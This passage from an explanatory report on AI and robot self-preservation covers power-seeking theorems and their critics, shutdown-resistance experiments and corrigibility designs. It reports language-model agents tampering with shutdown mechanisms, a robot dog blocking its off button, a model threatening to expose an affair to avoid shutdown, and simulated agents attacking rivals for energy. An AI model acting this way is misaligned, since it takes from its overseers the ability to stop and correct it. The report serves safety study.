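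This could change if a designer added a simulated operator who could stop the robot, and treated each stop like a fall. Training would then favor any movement that kept the robot away from the operator, just as it favors movements that keep it upright.

Gymnasium lets designers avoid teaching a robot that being stopped is bad. It has separate signals for "termination", when an event within the task ends the run, and "truncation", when something outside the task, such as a time limit, cuts it short. If the designer records an operator's stop as a truncation, the learning program can add an estimate of the reward the robot would have received had the run continued, so the stop doesn't count as a loss.

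### A theorem about most goals

The coffee problem shows that one goal can lead to self-preservation. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of goals can, which is harder to show. The researcher Alexander Turner thought the 2019 exchange was confused on this point. He thought the participants should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, or to result from training.

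Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; final version 2021) proved a result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* about optimal policies, the best possible rules for choosing actions given an agent's rewards. Their models are Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The version described here has a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. "Off" is a state that leads only to itself.

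They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor and R(s) is the reward in the current state. V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s under the best policy, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the fraction turns that total into a kind of average per step. If an agent can earn 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.99, V* is 100, and the formula gives 0.01/0.99 × 99 = 1.

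According to the theorem, if the futures an agent can reach from one state include a copy of those it can reach from another, after relabelling some states, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. According to a related theorem, if two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach any other way, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal. Both results hold for any discount factor.

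"Most" here means most of the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the states, which Turner and colleagues count. For example, suppose a robot can stay in the kitchen or the corridor, move between them, or switch itself off permanently. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Switching off is best only in the two assignments where "off" gets the 3, so staying on is best in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on would be best in 90 per cent of the assignments.

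Staying on is valuable here because it lets the robot choose where to go. If a coin toss decided which room it had to remain in, its expected reward for staying on would be the average of the two rooms' rewards. Staying on would then be better in two of the six assignments, worse in two, and equal in the other two.

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents that maximise their average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

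### What the critics dispute

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI threatens humanity. Something can be useful for many goals without every agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue it without going to extremes. Thorstad finds money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would seek to disempower humanity.

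This is a strong objection to the catastrophic conclusion, but it matters less for controlling a particular robot. A coffee robot that disables its off switch for ten minutes is already a problem for its operator, even if it would never do anything worse.

Two of Thorstad's other objections do affect the claim about shutdown. One replaces the single "off" state with a large group of connected, harmless states that he calls Dreamland, where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. Suppose the robot with two rooms could enter ten such states instead of switching off. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the twelve states, so entering Dreamland is best in ten out of twelve assignments. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there voluntarily.

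If that is right, designers have an easy remedy for shutdown resistance. But it seems more likely that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. A designer can model one real situation as a single state or as ten, and this choice shouldn't change what the robot does.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make robbery attractive, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't have the swapped values. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's rewards might favor staying on, but this doesn't show that training could easily have produced any of them.

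This objection doesn't apply to the coffee calculation, which starts from a known reward and doesn't count alternatives. An engineer who knows what a robot maximises can calculate whether it would gain by disabling its off switch. The theorem would be most useful when nobody knows the robot's goal, but that is also when it matters most which goals training is likely to produce.

In a draft paper, "Instrumental Convergence?", J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's desires are chosen at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow's later paper "Instrumental Divergence" finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that we can't show they would seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

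Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals, but they suggest strengthening the case with assumptions about the system's surroundings. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated their goals, self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. The coffee robot shows part of this effect, since raising its chance of being switched off from 5 to 50 per cent makes protecting the switch worth ten times as much.

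Thorstad also doubts that capable systems would pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an unacceptable plan when someone describes one, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task, where it might have to notice the problem itself.

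### From optimal policies to trained ones

The theorem describes agents that choose perfectly for a given reward, which no trained system does. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, then extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two follow-up results. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theorem to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided a designer can redirect them towards different goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

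A learned goal can differ from the one the designer rewarded. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. A robot might similarly learn to value staying switched on if that always accompanied reward during training. Its designers wouldn't have built in this motive, and the robot wouldn't need to derive it from each new task. Thorstad argues that such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and that many of the known examples come from very simple agents.

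Turner now warns against treating a reward function as an agent's goal. He argues that reward mainly determines how training changes the agent's internal workings, and that the resulting agent need not try to get reward. The coffee calculation applies directly to a planner that computes expected reward before it acts, but an engineer can't assume that a trained neural network makes any such calculation. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage at all.

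## How language-model agents behave when power or running time is threatened

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as software commands or robot movements. The model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, in which people and fictional machines usually want to stay alive. An agent that protects itself may be trying to finish its task, or it may be imitating that writing. Researchers have looked for self-protection by letting an agent's battery run low, making energy scarce in a simulated world, and telling an agent that it is about to be switched off.

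### Low battery

A language model controlling a robot can respond to a low battery much as a robot vacuum cleaner does. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot that had to scan three places while its simulated battery ran down. In repeated trials, it interrupted the task, drove back to its shelter, docked and recharged. However, the model could respond only between actions, so the robot might keep driving away from the shelter for a while after its battery became low.

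A charger that doesn't work is a harder problem. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as controllers of a small wheeled robot with a base like a robot vacuum cleaner's. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces. At each step, the model received camera images and a map, then chose an action such as driving, docking or checking the battery. In the main test, each model attempted each household delivery task five times. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95 per cent.

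The best-known episode happened while the team was still developing the test. The battery was at 19 per cent, the dock had malfunctioned, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first it responded sensibly, reporting that docking had failed and suggesting that someone check the dock's power and look for obstacles. After about twenty attempts, it was writing pages of mock error messages, therapy notes for a robot with "docking anxiety", and lyrics for a musical about failing to dock.

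The episode is weak evidence of distress about losing power. In the excerpts that Sharrock and colleagues printed, the battery reading stays at 19 per cent throughout, so the main change between replies was the growing record of failed attempts. A fully charged robot might produce similar text after failing twenty times to carry out the same instruction. The team also could not reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure, but wrote nothing like the earlier monologue.

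The episode prompted Sharrock and colleagues to run a deliberate test. They let the battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information. The information was on an open laptop at an empty desk, in a document about staff who were losing their jobs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the laptop. OpenAI's GPT-5 declined to share the text on the screen but said where the laptop was.

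Neither response shows that a low battery made the model less careful. Sharrock and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the test, and they report no comparison with a fully charged robot. Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, since it described the screen as an email inbox. GPT-5 gave the location only after the person offered to come and close the laptop, which would be a reason to help at any battery level. To measure the effect of low power, the team would have to repeat the same request many times at both full and low battery, using a document the model had already recognised as confidential.

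### Scarcity in simulated worlds

Simulations make it easy to threaten an agent's energy supply. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple creatures competing for food. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, and an agent that ran out died. The instructions listed the possible actions, including sharing energy and killing a neighbour to take its energy, but didn't include survival as a goal.

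In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and none available elsewhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. They suggest that GPT-4o's earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct, because the attacks became rarer once it was told the situation was a game. But a drive that mostly disappears after one added sentence doesn't look very robust. Every percentage in these results is also a multiple of one sixth,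 which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect.

Another experiment put survival in conflict with an assigned goal. The agents had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when the route crossed a poison zone and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied, with or without the poison.

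The refusals resemble the damage avoidance that engineers build into robots, and they are ambiguous in the same way as the coffee robot's behaviour. An agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has a reason to avoid the poison even if it cares only about the treasure. Masumori and Ikegami could have separated this motive from a desire to survive for its own sake by promising the agent that it would live just long enough to reach the treasure.

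Other simulations add varied examples but little clarity. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents shared a battery carefully until it ran out, then all moved in the same turn towards a forbidden power supply. Agents in *The Energy Society* (2026) stop operating when they use up their budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Thinking uses up their supply, as it did for Toda's fungus eater. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy for staying within that budget. That caution is sensible for all of these simulations, because a world that consists of energy, death and a list of actions closely resembles a survival game, and a model that has read about many such games may simply be playing one.

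### Shutdown during a task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest set of shutdown experiments, with more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Each model had a series of simple maths problems to solve. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut its machine down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

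In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of trials, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the instruction was to comply even if doing so interfered with the task, but in only 2 per cent when it was to give shutdown priority over literally any other instruction.

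Models were also less likely to obey an instruction not to interfere with shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, and it is awkward for developers who rely on such rules to keep an agent stoppable. Across all conditions with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of interference was 97 per cent.

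Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* moved the experiment to a robot dog. The language model controlling the dog had to patrol a room with a large red button marked as the dog's shutdown. Pressing the button would switch the robot off at its next action. The model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

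With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the two results don't conflict. The physical trials do show that the behaviour can occur when a model controls a body and a person has visibly asked it to stop. An emergency stop that the model couldn't access would still have halted the dog.

### Finishing the task or staying on

Researchers disagree about why the models did this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on transcripts that Palisade released. The team used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action let the shutdown go ahead. Each row below covers 1,000 runs.

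| Situation | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, with 500 runs each. The DeepMind team concluded that unclear priorities explained the behaviour better than an innate "survival drive" did. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a smaller replication in which o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's original prompts and in none with DeepMind's wording.

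The clearer wording ranked shutdown above the task and also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the second instruction, which told the model how to comply. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when Google DeepMind tried them, so a developer can't assume that any clear-sounding instruction will be enough.

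People who commented on the analysis raised a more basic objection. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will resist shutdown in order to finish its task, so DeepMind's explanation describes instrumental self-preservation. This is right, and the two sides agree more than it first appears. DeepMind's results count against a built-in or learned drive to survive for its own sake, but not against instrumental self-preservation, which would also explain the last row of the table, as with the coffee robot after its delivery.

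The remaining dispute is about how worrying this is. One participant argued that a goal from the user's instructions is much easier to control than one the model carries from job to job, because a developer can add an instruction that shutdown always comes first. Another replied that developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and that longer and harder tasks will give models more reasons to take these shortcuts. Grok 4's 67 per cent result after a fairly clear instruction supports the second view, although Thorstad points out that the problem was largely confined to that one model of the thirteen.

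Gemini may also have mistaken the shutdown message for part of the challenge. It raised this possibility in a third of the runs where it failed to comply without an advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the failures that came after one. A member of the DeepMind team compared the situation to an escape room, where a player would take an announcement that the game was ending early as another puzzle. This makes a survival motive less likely, but it isn't reassuring, because an agent could make the same mistake about a real shutdown order.

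In December 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, told the Guardian that advanced models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments and that people must remain able to switch them off. Virginia Dignum replied in a letter to the newspaper, comparing the behaviour to a laptop's low-battery warning, which also protects the machine's operation without anyone concluding that the laptop wants to live. Her comparison is a good reply to the idea that self-preservation is evidence of consciousness, but it works less well as a reply to the concern about control. An owner can ignore a low-battery warning, whereas the robot dog sometimes acted against the person who had pressed its button.

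### Separating the two motives

To tell task completion from a survival motive, an experimenter has to vary separately what happens to the task and what happens to the model. The instructions about shutdown should stay the same throughout, and they should not be so strong that every model obeys. The two motives then predict different results:

| What the shutdown does | A model that only wants to finish | A model that only wants to survive |
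|---|---|---|
| Ends the task, but someone restarts the model unchanged | Resists | Complies |
| Deletes the model, but another agent finishes the task | Complies | Resists |
| Ends the task and deletes the model | Resists | Resists |
| Ends neither | Complies | Complies |

The first two rows are the informative ones, but none of the shutdown experiments above includes both. DeepMind's replacement test comes closest to the survival threat, but the model had already been told that shutdown took priority, which could have hidden a mild preference for staying on.

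In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown controls, and others took money or computing time. The models used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Blocking the official procedure raised shortcut use from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs. Adding an existential threat to a job already described as critical lowered shortcut use by only half a percentage point. In a separate comparison where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the job.

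This fits the task-completion explanation well, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used the existential threat only when the official procedure was open. Models almost always finished their jobs in those conditions. A model that can finish its work within the rules has little reason to take a shortcut, whether or not it tends to protect itself. Combining the threat with a blocked procedure would be a more revealing test.

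*Survive at All Costs* (2026) added different sentences to the end of its test cases for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Without an added sentence, the model made risky choices 8.2 per cent of the time. A sentence stressing the model's own value raised this to 14.6 per cent, and one stressing its task raised it to 46.4 per cent. The sentence about the task also warned the model that it would become "nothing" once it was shut down, so we can't tell which half of the sentence had the effect.

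*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test that involves no unfinished task. A model judges whether to replace an AI system with an upgrade, playing the system already in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The facts are the same in both, so if the model exaggerates the drawbacks of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses them when it would be the replacement, the difference suggests a bias in its own favour. But the test measures only what a model recommends while playing a role, which doesn't show that it would interfere with a shutdown.

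In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports that the wider study covered 16 models and found self-preserving behaviour. The results are hard to interpret because the scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, and models sometimes cited their value to the organisation. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. According to the review, the two studies it examined tested only sudden, obvious threats, so they provide little evidence about agents that prepare quietly over a long period.

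### Results from newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., October 2026) tested seven newer ones. The researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents doing software work and collected each model's next response. The possible responses were to stop, postpone, refuse, or request a check of the shutdown request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. The main experiment produced 63,000 responses.

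Models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran both sets of benchmark tasks without the signature system, and hid false shutdown requests in files the agents had to read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden false request |
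|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4.6's much lower rates are not directly comparable with Grok 4's because the two tests measure different things. Schlatter's models could tamper with their shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues tested only whether a model obeyed a request that had already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Automated judges also easily recognised the command-line recordings as tests, so a model might behave better there than in real work.

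The pattern of refusals again suggests that the agents were trying to finish the task. In all three sets of the main experiment, non-compliance was lowest when the request said that the team had cancelled the job. The delivery robot with only a planner would behave similarly. On the command-line tasks, the most common stated reason for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious (38.6 per cent), followed by the importance of the task (22 per cent). Concern for the model's own survival was not among the common reasons. However, a stated reason doesn't prove a motive, and many responses gave no reason.

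One request was a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must stop at once. Without the signature system, this request unexpectedly produced more non-compliance than any other, at 20.6 per cent on the programming tasks and 31.1 per cent on the command-line tasks. In the main experiment, Kimi K3 took such a warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out, rather than to stop.

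Some models carried on after a signature check had confirmed the order to stop, and these cases made up 60.8 per cent of the failures to stop in the developers' sessions. Many other failures came from doubt about who was asking, which is sometimes justified. Qwen ignored all 32 false requests and nearly half of the genuine ones that had no signature, while Gemini obeyed almost every genuine request and 26 of the false ones.

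## How a robot with such drives can be kept stoppable

A stop control that cuts power to a robot's motors works whatever the robot's software does. The language model in Palisade's robot dog could interfere with a shutdown only because the shutdown went through software the model had access to. But the robot's goals still matter, because cutting the power is dangerous if the robot then falls on someone, and a button is useless if the robot avoids anyone who might press it.

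### What an emergency stop has to do

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the general rules for emergency stops. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, at any time and in every operating mode. The stop overrides everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions such as releasing a trapped person. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. If a robot's battery runs low during an emergency stop, the robot has to stay where it is, because driving to the charger would count as a restart.

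The person at the button also shouldn't have to consider what the stop will do before pressing it. The designer has to work that out in advance and make sure the stop creates no new hazard. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that the standard for electrical equipment on machines, IEC 60204-1, allows two of the three usual kinds of stop in an emergency:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Allowed as an emergency stop? | Likely effect on a walking humanoid |
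|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Yes | Collapses |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Yes | Can kneel or sit first |
| 2 | Stays on | No | Can stand still |

Category 0 suits a machine that stays in place without power, such as a lathe. A humanoid needs its motors to balance, so cutting their power could make it fall on the person who pressed the button. A drone that loses motor power at 30 metres hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at roughly 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Both need something like category 1, in which some self-protection continues during the stop, so that the humanoid can keep its balance while it kneels and the drone can control its descent.

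This exception becomes a loophole if the robot's main software decides when it is safe to cut the power, because the robot could then delay kneeling indefinitely. A designer could close the loophole with a separate circuit that starts a timer when someone presses the button and cuts the power after, say, three seconds, even if the robot is still standing. The robot might fall, but only if the controlled stop had failed. The same circuit could immediately stop recharging, repairs and the assigned task, leaving only balance and braking. A drone would need a longer timer, because it has to land first.

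### Standards for robots that can fall

ISO has not yet published a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for one, on the website of the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

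The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, open for comment within the committee, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, according to Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (February 2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin named falls after a loss of power as one of the new risks the standard has to address.

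The scope excludes flying robots, robots used outside industrial workplaces, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. A humanoid that does housework would need to meet other standards.

European Union law will change sooner. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The EU amended it in 2026 to fit better with its AI Act, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* still gives the same starting date.

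Several of the regulation's requirements bear on self-maintenance. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Losing power must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. This will be hard for a humanoid with a flat battery unless its joints lock or it keeps enough power in reserve to sit down. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The regulation also forbids changes to settings during learning if they could be hazardous. For example, a robot may learn to recharge earlier, but not to take longer over an emergency stop if the delay might hurt someone.

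The regulation generally excludes household appliances, military machines and aircraft, so it leaves out most robot vacuum cleaners, armed robots and drones. Its rule against blocking a stop applies only after someone has given the stop command. The emergency stop must be clearly visible and quick to reach, but a mobile robot with a visible, working button can still drive away from anyone who approaches it.

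### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its supervisor even without a drive to survive. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel through a corridor and 7 for using a longer route. A supervisor in the corridor turns it back on half of its trips there, and it gets no reward for those trips. If the robot averages the rewards from each route, it values the corridor at 5 and starts taking the longer route.

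In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for learning methods that don't have this effect. They treated the off switch as an interruption that forces the agent to change its behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises their finding that, if interruptions are not too frequent, *off-policy* methods can learn the best behaviour for their reward as if nobody had interfered. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning, estimates the value of the best available action even when the agent does something else.

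Halfway down the corridor, the best action is to continue, which is worth 10. An off-policy robot uses that value even if the supervisor then turns it back, so it keeps choosing the corridor.

This means fewer deliveries for the owner, since the robot now earns an average of 5 per trip when it could have earned 7. The robot also learns nothing from the interruptions. The supervisor may have turned it back because the floor was wet, but it will set off down the corridor again next time. The result also applies only to learning from past interruptions, so a planner that predicts a future one can still calculate what it would lose and try to prevent the interruption.

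### Paying a robot to be indifferent

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to add to such a planner's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. Their approach makes the planner indifferent to the switch by compensating it for what it would lose by being switched off.

The coffee robot has a reward of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of being switched off. If it also receives 1 for being switched off, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1, while disabling the switch is still worth 0.99. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even if it sees its operator coming.

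Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this method can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working, so it would take a lift that blocks the signal from a remote off switch even if doing so saved it only 0.01.

The reward for being switched off also has to be almost exactly right. If it is 1.1, the robot does better by getting itself switched off than by delivering the coffee. If it is 0.9, the robot leaves the switch alone when the risk of being switched off is 5 per cent, but disables it once the operator is about to press it. When the robot is certain that the operator will press the switch, only a reward between 0.99 and 1 works.

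Compensation based on the robot's average reward can go wrong in another way. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, but the coffee machine is broken on half of all mornings. When someone switches the robot off, it gets its average reward from mornings when nobody does. If it can arrange to be switched off on exactly the broken mornings, that average is 1, so it gets 1 every morning. Its overall average rises from 0.5 to 1, although it delivers no more coffee.

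Finally, an indifferent robot doesn't prepare for being stopped. If the stairs are slightly faster than the corridor, it takes them even when it is carrying hot coffee and its operator is likely to stop it halfway up. The reward it gets for being stopped makes up for the lost delivery but not for a spill or a fall, so the designer would have to penalize those separately.

### The off-switch game

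Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a robot the goal of doing what is best for a person but leave it uncertain what that is. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the person's decision to use the switch gives it evidence about what is best.

In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

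Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

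Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the person, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action with that value. Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure of the +10 has an expected value of 9.9 if it waits and 9.7 if it acts at once.

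This works only if the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If the robot expects to be switched off at random, it gains nothing by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options. The incentive to wait also disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note a limit of their game: the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. The game also covers only one decision, but a delivery robot makes thousands and could learn enough from the early ones to stop deferring later.

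### Adding a survival bonus

The robot in this game has no self-maintenance drive. The extension below, which is original to this report, adds a bonus b that the robot receives if it is still on at the end. Only the robot's payoff includes the bonus, and the person decides as before.

Acting at once is now worth −2 + b, since the robot certainly stays on. Waiting is worth 0.6 × (10 + b) = 6 + 0.6b, since the robot stays on only if the action is good.

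| Bonus b | Acting at once | Waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 | Wait |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | Wait |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | Equal |
| 25 | 23 | 21 | Act |

The robot bypasses the person once b exceeds 20, which is exactly the harm that the person would have prevented. This doesn't depend on the probabilities. Let p be the chance that the action is good, G its value if it is good, and H the harm if it is bad:

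Acting − waiting = [p(G + b) + (1 − p)(b − H)] − p(G + b) = (1 − p)(b − H)

The value of the good case cancels because the person would have allowed the action anyway. In the bad case, the robot gains b by acting but causes harm H. The factor 1 − p scales the difference but can't change which choice is better.

The bonus is therefore the amount of harm the robot will accept to stay on. A bonus of 6 is too small to matter when the possible harm is 20, but when the possible harm is 5, the robot ignores the person. A small reward for every step can also add up to a large b, as it did for the coffee robot.

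Making b negative isn't a safe solution either. If the robot's penalty for staying on is greater than the good action's benefit of 10, the robot switches itself off without proposing anything.

### When the person makes mistakes

People sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. In the extended game, such errors change the bonus that the robot needs before it bypasses the person:

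| The person's errors | Value of waiting, with no bonus | Robot acts at once if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Allows 10% of bad actions | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| Stops 10% of good actions | 5.4 | 16.1 |
| Both, at 10% | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| Both, at 30% | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Both, at 50% | −1.0 | 2.0 |

An operator who stops good actions lowers the threshold, because the robot loses both the 10 and its bonus. Allowing bad actions doesn't lower it by itself, since the result is the same as if the robot had acted at once. A designer who wants people to keep control should therefore take particular care to prevent unnecessary stops, for instance by showing the operator clearly what the robot is about to do.

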